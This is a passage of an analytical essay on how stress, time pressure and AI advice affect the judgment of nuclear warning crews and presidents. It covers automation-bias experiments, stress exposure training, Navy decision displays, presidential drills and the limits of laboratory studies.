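The nuclear record is too short to prove that people can be relied on. It contains five alarms, counting the radar alarm of October 1979 and treating June 1980 as one case, and people handled all of them without disaster. If each had carried a 45% chance of ending in disaster, the chance of surviving all five would still have been about 5% (0.55⁵), so the record cannot rule out even a very high risk. It may also be skewed toward good outcomes, because if an alarm had ended in nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study it.

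Most of these alarms also happened when there was no superpower crisis. The main exception was 1983. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the political scientist Scott Sagan thinks officials might have launched bombers or done worse if the American alarms had coincided with serious tension or a Soviet missile test. Unlike the crew of the Vincennes, the officers in the nuclear alarms were not in combat.

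The accounts differ in quality. Odom wrote about the October 1979 alarm within hours, but Petrov and Brzezinski told their stories years later, after it was clear that the alarms were false. Even honest memories can be badly wrong. Several of the Vincennes crew told investigators that the airliner had been descending, but the ship's recordings show that it climbed from take-off until the missiles hit it.

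## Do stress and short deadlines make people follow the machine?

The officers who handled the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 had only minutes, yet they doubted what their screens showed. They could check the alarm against other evidence. An AI system might instead give a crew one finished assessment, which a frightened officer in a hurry might accept or dismiss too quickly.

Automation bias includes both following a machine's output despite evidence against it and missing something because the machine gave no alert. A driver might follow a navigation system down a road that is plainly closed, or miss an exit because the system did not announce it. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's output when following it would have been right, as when a driver ignores a correct warning about a traffic jam.

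A short deadline could make people rely on a machine too much or too little. Checking a machine's answer takes time, so people in a hurry may accept it unchecked. But changing one's mind also takes time, so people who have already formed a view may keep it whatever the machine reports. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2008 experiment in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and a 2022 experiment in which they relied less.

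### Cadets and unknown aircraft

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested automation bias in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile, with 7 or 10 seconds to compare the shape of each one's wings, wing tips and tail with a guide. In most rounds, they then received advice that was said to come from either an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

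The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. All 702 had attended university and were 25 or younger. The table covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
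| Followed wrong advice, adjusted share of trials where the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected right advice, by the researchers' count | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The adjusted rates are higher mainly because they leave out trials in which the AI was right, so nobody could have followed wrong advice. The AI was wrong about half the time, so the cadets' 20 errors came from roughly 258 trials, a rate of 7.8%. Kahn and colleagues' figure of 8.3% also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

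The cadets may have resisted wrong advice partly because they were better at the task. In practice rounds without a time limit, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have little reason to stick with their answer when advice contradicts it. The gap in errors remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are only a rough measure of skill.

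The last row may overstate how often people reject right advice, which it puts far above how often they follow wrong advice. The 236 cadets judged five easier aircraft each, 1,180 in all, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice. That makes about 524 trials with advice, so the 516 in the table must be nearly all of them, including those in which the cadet and the AI already agreed. A cadet who was right, saw that the AI agreed and changed nothing seems to have been counted as rejecting right advice. If so, the 44% is weak evidence of algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues also warn that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

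The cadets also changed more of their answers when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5%) than when they described it as still being tested (4.6%). It made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. Kahn and colleagues see the response to testing as a sign of well-judged trust, and in real life it might be. In the experiment, though, the description was no guide to accuracy, because the adviser described as well tested was wrong just as often.

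Everyone in the experiment had a time limit, so the results cannot show what effect it had. No one was frightened either, and the cadets had little at stake, since they took part for extra credit worth 0.1% of a course.

### Experiments that vary the time

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) compared people with and without a clock. Its 316 online participants played doctors treating sick aliens and used a list of rules to work out which medicine suited each patient. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw its advice along with the puzzle, while others had to give their own answer before seeing it. The clock allowed 60 seconds per patient, but participants could take longer.

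A score of 1 in the table means always choosing the best medicine, and a second-best choice earned half a point. "Poor advice" includes wrong and second-best recommendations.

| | No clock | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Score without AI | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Score with advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Score with advice after own answer | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Followed poor advice when it came first | 41% | 59% |
| Followed poor advice after own answer | 36% | 44% |

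Time pressure clearly made people follow more poor advice when they saw the advice before answering. The rise was smaller among people who answered before seeing the advice. That rise could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two groups' rises. In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people alternate between blocks with and without time pressure and found no significant rise. People who had worked under time pressure kept working quickly after it was removed, which may have hidden an effect.

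People under time pressure still did better with the AI's advice. They scored 0.51 on their own and 0.74 when they saw the advice first, while the AI alone would have scored 0.70. A hurried person who follows a better-informed machine will copy more of its mistakes but still make fewer mistakes overall. Making fewer mistakes overall is a good result across dozens of alien patients, but it is less reassuring in an alert, where one mistake could be irreversible.

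*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares two other experiments that help to reconcile the rival predictions. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI's prediction of a student's performance at the start of each task, and people moved further away from wrong predictions when they had more time. Cao and colleagues had people estimate quantities and solve spatial puzzles before they saw the AI's advice, and people with more time to reconsider were more likely to switch from their own answer to the AI's.

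In both cases, people short of time stayed close to the first answer they had, whether it was the machine's or their own. This is anchoring, and it explains the opposite results better than a general liking or dislike of machines does. It does not explain why Swaroop and colleagues saw no fall in reliance when advice came second. Unlike Cao and colleagues, they did not set separate time limits for answering and reconsidering.

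People can accept more advice without making more mistakes. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people agreed blindly less often when they had enough time after receiving the advice. Someone with an extra minute might accept more good advice and less bad advice, which a single acceptance rate would not show.

### Do experts behave differently?

None of those participants were experts in the task. Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 pathology specialists, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later they judged the images again, this time with an AI's estimate beside each one. They had a time limit for half of the images in each session.

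In about 7% of cases, wrong AI advice led the specialists to abandon an estimate that had been right. This happened no more often under time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth. The specialists also gave the machine's number more weight when they were short of time. Researchers often measure this weight as

(final estimate − first estimate) / (machine's estimate − first estimate).

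*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports average scores on a closely related measure, apparently from the same experiment. A score of 0 means ignoring the machine and 1 means adopting its answer. The average was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it. If an officer put the chance of an attack at 20% and an AI reported 90%, the officer would move to 54% without time pressure and 59% with it. Most of that change would come from seeing the AI's estimate, and only a little from the deadline.

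The specialists felt almost equally confident with and without a time limit (3.63 and 3.65 out of 5). If the same were true of warning officers, commanders could not tell from the officers' reported confidence that they had relied more on the machine. More experienced specialists relied on the AI less, which fits the cadets' results, although neither group was judging something that nobody has ever seen.

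Mastrianni and colleagues gave 35 emergency clinicians and surgeons a limited time to decide whether injured children in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Sometimes an AI display summarised the patient's condition, and sometimes it also recommended a treatment. The participants made better decisions with the summary and recommendation than with no AI, even though some recommendations were wrong. The summary alone did not clearly improve their decisions.

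The recommendation appeared at the end of each case, after many clinicians had begun to form their own view. Some used it as a check, while others thought it lacked nuance and could bias them. The results show that hurried experts can benefit from a machine, but the researchers did not vary the time limit, so they could not tell whether hurry changes how much experts trust it.

### Workload, lost sleep and fear

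An officer in an alert would also have phones to answer and checklists to complete. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people monitor an automated system in a flight simulation. Those who had no other task noticed most of the system's failures, but those who also had to steer and manage fuel missed many, especially if its reliability had stayed constant. Rosbach and colleagues note that most research links automation bias to multitasking, although it also occurs when people have only one task.

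This kind of error matters when the machine flags nothing. A crew that relied on software to flag faulty data might overlook a fault the software had missed, even if contradictory readings were visible. Kahn and colleagues could not test for such errors because their cadets could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

Lost sleep can have the opposite effect. In 2011 Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had people diagnose faults in a simulated control task with an automated aid, once during the day and once at night after more than 20 hours awake. When tired, participants checked the aid more carefully and were less prone to automation bias. They also did worse on a secondary task, so they seem to have compensated for their tiredness by concentrating on the main one. A tired officer might likewise check the machine's assessment more carefully but miss a colleague's question.

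Fear is harder to study, and the evidence is less direct. People who feel threatened tend to adjust less from a number they already have than people who feel able to cope. Fear might therefore have the same effect as a deadline, keeping people close to whichever figure they had first, the machine's or their own. Attentional narrowing would increase the machine's influence if its verdict were the most conspicuous thing on the screen.

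Hou and colleagues interviewed 25 American ambulance clinicians, who regularly work under acute stress. Many worried that AI would be unreliable, miss the context or slow them down. Their answers suggest that some would ignore it in an emergency, but people cannot always predict how they will behave under stress. Hou and colleagues also describe an experiment by LeBlanc and others in which paramedics handled a simulated heart emergency. Under high stress, the paramedics still completed well-rehearsed checklist steps, but they communicated less well, remembered less of the case and performed worse overall. A frightened crew might therefore be more likely to compare an AI's assessment with the raw sensor data if it had practised doing so than if it had to think of the comparison for itself.

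After a machine has failed, people may also distrust the wrong part of it. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people commanded aircraft in a naval game with one AI adviser for attack and another for defence. They had 30 seconds for each decision but learned the final score only at the end of the game. After a bad result, they often blamed the wrong adviser and changed decisions that had little to do with the failure. Warning crews may wait months to learn what caused a false alarm, so they could also blame a sensor that had worked properly.

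### When the advice comes, and who can check it

If anchoring is the main mechanism, the order in which an officer sees information during an alert should matter a great deal. An officer who sees an AI's assessment before the sensor data would be in the position of Swaroop's participants who got advice first, and would probably lean towards that assessment. One who had already read the satellite and radar displays would be more likely to keep their own interpretation, which would protect against a wrong assessment from the AI but also make a correct one less useful.

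After a week of threats and troop movements, a president might already be convinced that the enemy was about to strike. That president would readily accept a machine's report of an attack and might resist a later report from the machine that the sensors were faulty. A president surprised in a calm week would have no such view, and the first assessment on the call could anchor the president's judgment.

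Under time pressure, Swaroop's participants took 55 seconds per patient when they had to answer before seeing the advice, and 41 seconds when the advice came with the puzzle. The extra 14 seconds would matter little to an officer with five minutes, but would take up nearly half the time of an officer with thirty seconds.

To check an AI's answer, people also need other evidence to compare it with. The cadets had the picture in front of them. An officer has the separate sensor readings, if the display still shows them, but there may be only one kind of reading until any missiles would have come within radar range. A president could do little to check the assessment beyond asking which sensors had reported and whether the crew agreed with it.

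The cadets' response to a mere description suggests that crews and leaders would trust a system more if its makers called it well tested. That description could be true and still mislead, because in a calm period nearly all the alarms from even a highly accurate system could be false. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones, so an excellent record could leave a crew less prepared for the system to be wrong.

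### Too much information, or more time to check?

Slovic, the psychologist who studies numbing to mass death, and the security scholar Herbert Lin think the larger danger is that AI could give leaders more information than they can absorb during a crisis (*AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, 2026, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists). Warnings, images and interpretations can now arrive faster than people can digest them. Even accurate reports can mislead, as in Slovic and Lin's example of an AI that correctly detects mobile missile launchers moving, which a worried official sees as possible preparation for something worse.

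Slovic and Lin return to the fictional war with Iran to show that accurate facts are not enough. When people saw only one nuclear option, they supported it at almost the same rate whether it would kill 100,000 civilians or two million (31.6% and 27.6%). This is good evidence that accurate information can fail to change people's judgments, but the participants had only one short text to read, so it is not evidence about overload.

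Recent military experience gives the warning more weight. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with the help of the AI-enabled Maven system. Former officials told O'Connor that the software largely worked as designed, but that people may be unable to keep up with it. Critics raised the same concern at a Washington hearing covered in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

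People can also act on a machine's mistake when they are not overloaded. Lillis and Cohen (2026) report in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the US military used AI that spring to produce a false report claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning a response because of that single report.

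AI may instead reduce the load by doing the sorting. Kahn and colleagues cite an American unit that used Maven to find targets with 20 people, about as well as a team of more than 2,000 had during the invasion of Iraq. The clinicians in Mastrianni's study took no longer to decide when the display included additional information from an AI. A system that combined hundreds of missile tracks into one clear picture could give an officer time to ask whether the data made sense.

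Whether people use the time they save for checking depends on what their job rewards. Swaroop's hurried participants had to treat as many patients as possible, so when the advice came first they used only 41 of the 60 seconds allowed and moved on to the next patient. In the Iran war, according to an analyst O'Connor quotes, commanders used AI mainly to generate as many targets as they could. A warning crew has one judgement to make, so it has more reason to slow down. But faster software will not make the radars detect a long-range missile any sooner, and a crew that finished its assessment three minutes early might just bring the president into the call that much earlier, with no more evidence to check the assessment against.

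## Can training and better displays prepare crews and leaders?

A crew is more likely to use spare minutes to check a machine's assessment if it has practised doing so. But practice in a calm classroom may not be enough. In *Stress Exposure Training*, Driskell and Johnston cite an experiment in which training without time pressure improved people's decisions only when they later made them without time pressure. Psychologists designed stress exposure training to fix this. Trainees learn about stress and skills for coping with it, then practise the task under increasing stress.

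### A drill in three phases

The method grew out of stress inoculation training, a treatment for phobias, pain and anger. An instructor might begin by telling a warning crew that during an alert their hearts will pound, several phones will ring at once, and they will want to stare at the missile count. The instructor would also tell them how to respond, such as by looking back at the radar status after every interruption. People who expect a pounding heart should waste less attention on it. In a 1996 experiment that Driskell and Johnston describe, people who received this kind of information before a stressful decision task felt less anxious and made fewer errors than people who did not.

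The crew then learns the skills at an easy pace. Officers who will have to answer phones while comparing sensor readings should practise the two tasks together, because practising each alone does not seem to help people combine them.

The instructor adds stress only after that. The crew might handle an alarm with ten minutes to decide, then with five minutes and a lot of noise, and finally with a general on the line demanding an answer. Driskell and Johnston advise against starting at full intensity, which can interfere with learning. They also cite evidence that the training works only if trainees experience some success.

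### Calmer, and somewhat better

*The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance* (Saunders, Driskell and colleagues, 1996) combined 37 studies with 1,837 participants in total. The last column of the table assumes that the groups are equal in size and that scores follow a bell curve.

| Outcome | Correlation with training | Untrained people the average trained person did better than, out of 100 |
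|---|---|---|
| Less anxiety about the task itself | 0.51 | 88 |
| Less anxiety in general at the time | 0.37 | 79 |
| Better performance | 0.30 | 73 |

The training reduced people's anxiety more than it improved their performance. Only 11 of the 70 results measured performance, and only one of those came from outside a laboratory. Extra sessions reduced anxiety further but did not further improve performance, so a longer course might make a crew feel more prepared without helping it perform better.

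Training correlated more strongly with performance when trainees acted out the coping skills (0.48) than when they only imagined using them (0.16). This suggests that a president would learn more from taking part in a mock conference call than from hearing one described.

A later meta-analysis of studies in sport and law enforcement, *Pressure Training for Performance Domains*, found that practising under pressure improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations after one outlier was excluded, with a plausible range from 0.43 to 1.12. Both novices and experienced people benefited.

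In 2011 the Dutch researchers Arne Nieuwenhuys and Raôul Oudejans tested whether training under threat helps police officers shoot accurately. They had 27 officers shoot at an opponent who sometimes fired back with soap cartridges, which hurt. At first the officers shot less accurately when the opponent fired back. Among those who then trained against such an opponent, accuracy no longer dropped under fire, and this was still true four months later. But the officers were practising their aim, so the result may not apply to warning officers, who have to judge whether an attack is under way.

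### Does the benefit carry over?

No instructor can reproduce the fear of a real nuclear attack, so stress training is useful in an alert only if its benefits carry over to a stressor that crews haven't trained for. Driskell, Johnston and Salas (2001), in *Does stress training generalize to novel settings?*, tested whether the benefits carry over in two experiments. In one, people trained to work under either noise or time pressure and then worked under the other stressor. In the second, people trained on one task and then did a different one under stress. The training reduced the stress people reported and improved their performance, and both benefits lasted after the switch.

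The result is encouraging, but learning to cope with noise may not prepare people for terror. Each person also did the task three times, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the experiment.

In *Stress training improves performance during a stressful flight*, McClernon, McCauley and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned 30 people with no flying experience to either stress training in a simulator or a control group. The trained group later performed better in a real aircraft, where there was a little real danger. *Stress effects on transfer from virtual environment flight training* (2009), a dissertation that McCauley supervised, found that stress training in a virtual environment also weakened people's physical stress responses in a later simulator session. The two projects are so similar that they probably should not count as independent evidence.

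### The Navy after the Vincennes

The US Navy set up its research programme on tactical decision-making under stress after the Vincennes shot down the airliner. According to Johnston and Paris, the programme showed that stress exposure training, team leader training and critical thinking training all improved performance.

Driskell and Johnston describe an experiment in which members of three-person teams under stress paid less attention to the group and concentrated on their own part of the task, which made the team perform worse. Teams that had practised giving each other feedback in a realistic simulation kept a broader view and did better. A warning crew could have the same problem if one officer noticed a faulty data link and assumed the others had seen it too.

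Johnston, Paris and Smith's *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* describes a Navy drill in which a six-person team plays a 30-minute scenario set in the Persian Gulf. An aircraft takes off and heads for the ship, but under the rules the crew may not warn it until it has left its own country's airspace. By then it may already be close enough to fire. After the run, an instructor replays the scenario, pauses it at that moment and asks the team how they would handle it next time. The team then goes over its own mistakes. In a second run, the person playing the captain leads the discussion, with little help from the instructor.

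This is the quick, unambiguous feedback that people need to develop skill, and crews could use the same method for missile alarms. An instructor could pause a recording of a false alarm at the third minute and show what each sensor had reported by then.

### A display that lists the evidence against itself

The Navy also redesigned the screens. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, report that experienced officers using the existing displays mixed up track numbers and misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Some also kept their first assessment of a threat whatever they learned later. The new design puts an arrow beside each aircraft's altitude to show whether it is climbing or descending, and plots its past movements so that officers don't have to remember them.

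One panel, called "basis for assessment", shows the evidence for and against the current assessment of an aircraft. It also lists what is unknown and what an officer must assume to accept that assessment. A version for missile warning might look like this five minutes into an alarm.

| Current assessment: attack | Example |
|---|---|
| Evidence for | A satellite reports 12 missiles |
| Evidence against | No sign that the other side has prepared for war |
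| Unknown | Radars cannot yet see missiles at this distance |
| Assumption | The satellite data are live and not from a test |

The "unknown" row could help most, because a line of text explaining why the radar screen is empty is harder to overlook than the empty screen itself.

Morrison and colleagues tested an earlier version with eight expert teams, each of which played two scenarios with the new display and two without. With the display, teams identified more of the critical contacts early and halfway through the scenarios, but not by the end. They were also more likely to take defensive action in time against an imminent threat, and they spent less effort asking each other for clarification.

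The researchers tested the display as a whole and could not measure what each panel contributed, so the experiment does not show that listing the evidence on both sides prevents mistakes. Officers mostly looked at the panels that gave a quick picture of a contact. They thought the evidence panel would help them avoid firing on friendly or neutral aircraft, especially when the data conflicted and they had time to read it. The display most clearly improved officers' responses to real threats, whereas a false alarm calls for restraint.

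### What missile crews practise

Launch crews decode an order, check that it is authentic and carry it out. Unlike warning crews, they do not judge whether an attack is real. In *Who's at the trigger when the president calls a nuclear strike*, McIntyre recorded one of the drill messages that bomber, submarine and missile crews practise with.

Larger tests are less frequent. Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* mentions simulated launches of Minuteman missiles twice a year. Strategic Command also runs an annual exercise, Global Thunder, which began on 21 October in 2025, according to The Aviationist's *STRATCOM Kicks Off Global Thunder 26 Nuclear Command & Control Exercise* (2025). In an earlier year, six bomber and missile wings responded to a series of mock nuclear threats, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drilling to Avert Doomsday*. The results are classified,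 and the Nautilus Institute warns that the official methods may overstate how reliably the command system would work in a war.

Launch officers also took monthly written exams, and in January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing the answers. Its inquiry implicated about 90 officers. The pass mark was 90%, but commanders used the scores to decide promotions, so officers believed anything below 100% could damage their careers. Many who cheated could probably have passed honestly. The Air Force removed nine commanders and switched to grading the exams as pass or fail.

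Near-perfect accuracy is a sensible goal for someone decoding a launch order, because the order has one correct reading. It is less suitable for warning officers, who sometimes have to report that they are unsure. Although the Malmstrom inquiry did not concern warning crews, a warning crew whose careers depended on perfect scores would have a similar reason to hide doubts and mistakes, and instructors could not correct the mistakes that stayed hidden.

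### Which presidents have rehearsed?

Kos and Gibbons (2025) write in *A Sobering Duty* that Harry Truman had known about the atomic bomb for only months when he told the military not to drop another without his approval. Later presidents received briefings on the war plans, but only two are known to have rehearsed a response to a missile attack.

| President | What the records show | Rehearsed a response? |
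|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower | Photographed at a civil defence exercise in July 1957 | Not shown |
| Kennedy | Briefed on the war plan in September 1961 | Not shown |
| Nixon | Briefed in January 1969, then "avoided" the subject | Not shown |
| Ford | "Hardly enthusiastic" about the subject | Not shown |
| Carter | Joined a simulated missile attack conference in October 1977 and walked through drills that November | Yes |
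| Reagan | Went through a simulated conference in November 1981 | Yes, at least as a run-through |

The photograph of Eisenhower appears in an article by Burr (2025). The remarks about Nixon and Ford come from one general, whose conversation William Odom of the White House staff recorded in 1977. They suggest reluctance but don't show that either man refused to take part in an exercise.

Carter's exercise is the best documented. On 6 October 1977 he joined a secret conference call about a simulated attack by Soviet land-based missiles. His deputy national security adviser, David Aaron, quoted by the National Security Archive, remembered that more than 20 people were on the line and that Carter asked how he could take advice from people he did not know. The White House then cut the number of participants, and planners simplified the book of strike options.

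Even the preparations exposed faults that briefing the president would not have revealed. One rehearsal never took place because the defence secretary could not get all the commanders onto a secure call. Brzezinski missed another because the duty officer forgot to contact the White House switchboard.

Carter practised an easier case than he might have faced. Officials chose an attack by land-based missiles for the exercise because it would "give time for dialogue". They estimated 17 minutes of warning for such an attack and a little over five for one from submarines. The available records do not show whether he ordered a launch before or after the imaginary warheads landed, or at all. On 28 November he went through the procedures again with his advisers, and wrote in his diary that no president had done so before.

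Reagan went through a simulated missile attack conference at the Pentagon on 17 November 1981, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*. The following March, in a large exercise called Ivy League 82, former secretary of state William Rogers played the president, while Reagan was scheduled to watch parts of it. According to the Star Tribune, Cold War presidents traditionally sat in on exercises but did not play their own role, so that nobody could learn how they would respond in a real crisis. Carter seems to have been an exception.

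In a letter to the Washington Times, the emergency manager Kelly McKinney claims that every president since Carter has declined to rehearse. He gives no evidence, and Reagan's run-through is evidence against the claim. The National Security Archive considers it an open question whether any later president took part in an exercise like Carter's. The lack of public records is only weak evidence that none did, because officials ordered participants in his exercise to destroy any tapes and transcripts of it.

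### What drills can teach by accident

If every drill ends in a launch, crews and leaders may learn to expect one. A Strategic Command general told Breaking Defense (2017) that the options given to a president always include doing nothing, but he said that in the command's war games, a conventional war with a nuclear power such as Russia tends to turn nuclear eventually. The briefing papers for Carter's exercise listed three responses to a surprise attack, all of which appear to have been nuclear strikes.

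Nobody has tested whether such exercises make a real launch more likely. Research on overlearning, which means practising a skill well past the point of getting it right, offers indirect support. In one study, soldiers who had overlearned how to take a machine gun apart and reassemble it made 65% fewer errors eight weeks later. Driskell and Johnston warn that this much repetition can also make people persist with a response after it has stopped being correct. This risk is small for a crew decoding a message but serious for an officer judging an alarm.

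Leaders can also learn caution from an exercise that ends badly. In the 1983 war game Proud Prophet, US defence secretary Caspar Weinberger and the country's top general followed standard policy, and the first exchanges killed half a billion people in the simulation. The Yale professor Paul Bracken argues that the game moderated the Reagan administration's thinking about nuclear war, although much of the record is still secret.

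Grading can reward the wrong habit too. Suppose a crew judges 20 practice alarms, and compare three ways of doing it.

| Practice alarms | Score for confirming every alarm | Score for dismissing every alarm | Score for checking and being right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 attacks | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| 10 attacks, 10 false alarms | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 20 false alarms | 0% | 100% | 90% |

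If every practice alarm is an attack, a crew that never looks at the evidence gets a perfect score, and a careful crew looks worse. An even mix of attacks and false alarms rewards checking the evidence, but it makes attacks seem more common than they are. Instructors should therefore tell crews that half of the drills are attacks, and that this mix was chosen only to make the practice useful.

Stress exposure training aims partly to build confidence, which is a drawback if the crew's judgement has not improved as well. Instructors could ask crews for a probability at each stage and later compare it with the correct answer. This would show crews how reliable their confidence was, at least in the scenarios the instructors had written.

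Skills also fade. Driskell and Mullen (1995), in *Simulation and Training for Stress Environments*, report that the extra retention from overlearning (practice beyond mastery) disappears after about five or six weeks, and recommend refresher training every three or four. Crews who train monthly nearly meet that schedule. For a president who rehearses only once after taking office, a short card of questions to ask may be more useful than a memorised procedure.

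### Practising doubt

The best reason to change the exercises is that crews and leaders have to recognise a false alarm as well as respond to an attack. Carter's Pentagon had begun to change them. After he asked how vulnerable the warning satellites were, planners wrote scenarios in which saboteurs or submarine missiles cut the satellites' links to the ground, but these still assumed that the attack was real.

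A fuller set of exercises would include a test tape on live screens, a satellite alarm that the radars never confirm, and a wrong AI assessment presented with high confidence. There is some evidence that the last would help. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner and colleagues, people who had experienced a diagnostic aid's failures during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than people who had not. The experiment had only 24 participants, and checking more did not guarantee catching every error. The AI should also be right in some drills, or crews will learn to ignore it.

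The most useful addition to a president's training might be a practice call in which waiting is a real option. An adviser could say that the radars should detect any missiles in four minutes and explain which forces would survive if the president waited. In some runs the radars would show nothing. Other runs would include a real attack that destroyed the silos, because a president who practised only with false alarms would learn the dangerous habit of assuming that every alarm is false.

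Military planners could object that such practice would teach hesitation, and that an enemy who learned of it might doubt that the United States would respond. Including scenarios in which the attack is real answers the first objection in part. Secrecy helps with the second, but it can also limit what others learn. Destroying the records of Carter's exercise protected his privacy but left his successors unable to learn from what he did. Discussing an exercise privately with the president straight afterward, before any records are destroyed, would at least let the president learn from it.

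## How far do laboratory findings apply to a real nuclear alert?

Ecological validity is how far a study's results hold in the real setting of interest. No researcher has studied decisions during a nuclear attack, so applying findings about stress, deadlines or AI advice to a missile alert is extrapolation. The differences between the studies and a real alert don't all distort the findings in the same direction.

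| Gap | Likely effect on the findings | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Milder stress | Understate the harm | A mock job interview is much less frightening than a missile warning |
| Low stakes | Unclear | High stakes make people try harder but also frighten them |
| Students instead of experts | Overstate the harm to officers on practised tasks | Practised skills survive stress better |
| Individuals instead of teams | Unclear | Colleagues may catch a mistake or all make the same one |
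| Familiar tasks | Overstate people's skill | Fire officers have seen many fires, but nobody has seen a nuclear attack |
| Knowing that it is only a study | Understate the fear | Participants expect researchers to keep them safe |

The best evidence on any of these gaps comes from US Army research in the 1950s and concerns people who know they are in a study.

### Soldiers who believed they were in danger

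*Human Psychophysiological Response to Stress* (Berkun, Bialek and Berry, 1959) reports research on why soldiers fail to use their training in battle. The researchers first tried to imitate combat. Soldiers crossed rope bridges about 60 feet up while explosions went off and live rounds passed overhead, and most said they had enjoyed it. Others endured three days of harassment with little sleep and cold rations, but were, if anything, less upset than a control group that had spent the time reading and playing cards. The researchers concluded that soldiers trusted the Army not to expose them to real harm outside combat.

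They therefore began staging accidents instead of adding danger. In one experiment, a soldier sat alone at a radio post in a canyon and heard that artillery shells were landing in the wrong place. Explosions began nearby and his transmitter seemed to fail, so he had to repair it before a helicopter could find him. Ten of the 29 soldiers in this situation ran away. None of the 40 soldiers in the control groups, who had to make the same repair for harmless reasons, ran away.

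The soldiers who stayed were no slower on average than the control groups, but their times varied more on three of the four measures. An experimenter who counted only completed repairs would have missed the most serious effect of fear, and asking the soldiers how they felt would not have revealed it clearly either. On a scale from 1 to 11, the threatened soldiers rated their stress at 8.2 and the others at 7.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

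In another experiment, 28 soldiers each connected some wires and threw a switch, which set off an explosion. A voice on an intercom reported that a man was badly hurt and asked whether the soldier had done the wiring correctly. The soldier then had to repair a telephone to call an ambulance. Among the control soldiers, 23 repaired the telephone to order rations and 20 were told the repair was a test. The soldiers who needed to call an ambulance were the slowest to repair the telephone, although they had the most reason to hurry.

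Berkun and colleagues reported significance levels instead of effect sizes. If they used ordinary t-tests, we can calculate the minimum size of each difference from the significance level and the group sizes. The first three rows of the table compare the soldiers who feared they had injured someone with those taking a test. The last row gives Shields and colleagues' laboratory average for comparison.

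| Task | Effect of stress | Unstressed people outperformed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the repair | At least −0.7 | 24 or fewer |
| Connecting plugs from a diagram | At least −0.6 | 27 or fewer |
| Moving 20 wires | At least −1.0 | 16 or fewer |
| Working memory under heavy load, laboratory stress | −0.30 | 38 |

These effects are at least two to three times the laboratory average, although significant differences found in small experiments tend to be overestimates. The soldiers also reacted to a warning light about as quickly as the control groups, so fear did not slow everything they did.

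In interviews, most of the soldiers said their confusion had peaked when they first tried to follow the repair instructions, and that they had calmed down once they started working. One could not remove a screwed-down cover and never thought to use the screwdriver on the shelf beside him. Another convinced himself that the intercom messages were for somebody else and did nothing, which looks like defensive avoidance. The early confusion is a reason to doubt that the first minutes of stress are harmless, even though the small dice-game experiment might suggest they are.

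*Experimental studies of psychological stress in man* (Berkun, Bialek and colleagues, 1962) continued the work on fear of death and injury. *Performance Decrement under Psychological Stress* (Berkun, 1964) reported that more experienced soldiers did better than trainees under threat but worse without it. This supports the view that student experiments overstate how much a trained crew's performance would suffer. The experienced soldiers may not have taken the harmless version seriously, in which case tests without threat may also underestimate experts.

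But experience probably protects only some abilities. *Cognitive Resilience to Psychological Stress in Military Personnel* points out that different military jobs rely on different mental skills, so a result for artillery crews may not hold for air traffic controllers. Such a result may not hold for warning officers either.

### Why nobody can repeat these experiments

The soldiers had not agreed to take part. The researchers considered volunteers impractical because the accidents had to come as a surprise. They monitored each soldier throughout, kept medical help nearby, and had a psychologist explain the deception afterwards. Interviews a week or two later found no lasting harm, but these were new recruits answering the Army's own researchers.

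Ethical norms now generally condemn deceiving participants, especially when the deception involves violence, according to *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*. In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) say that nobody can now directly repeat Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which people believed they were giving a stranger dangerous electric shocks. Berkun's design would not work with informed consent, because a soldier who knew that the shells were fake would have no reason to run.

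### Survival schools and police under fire

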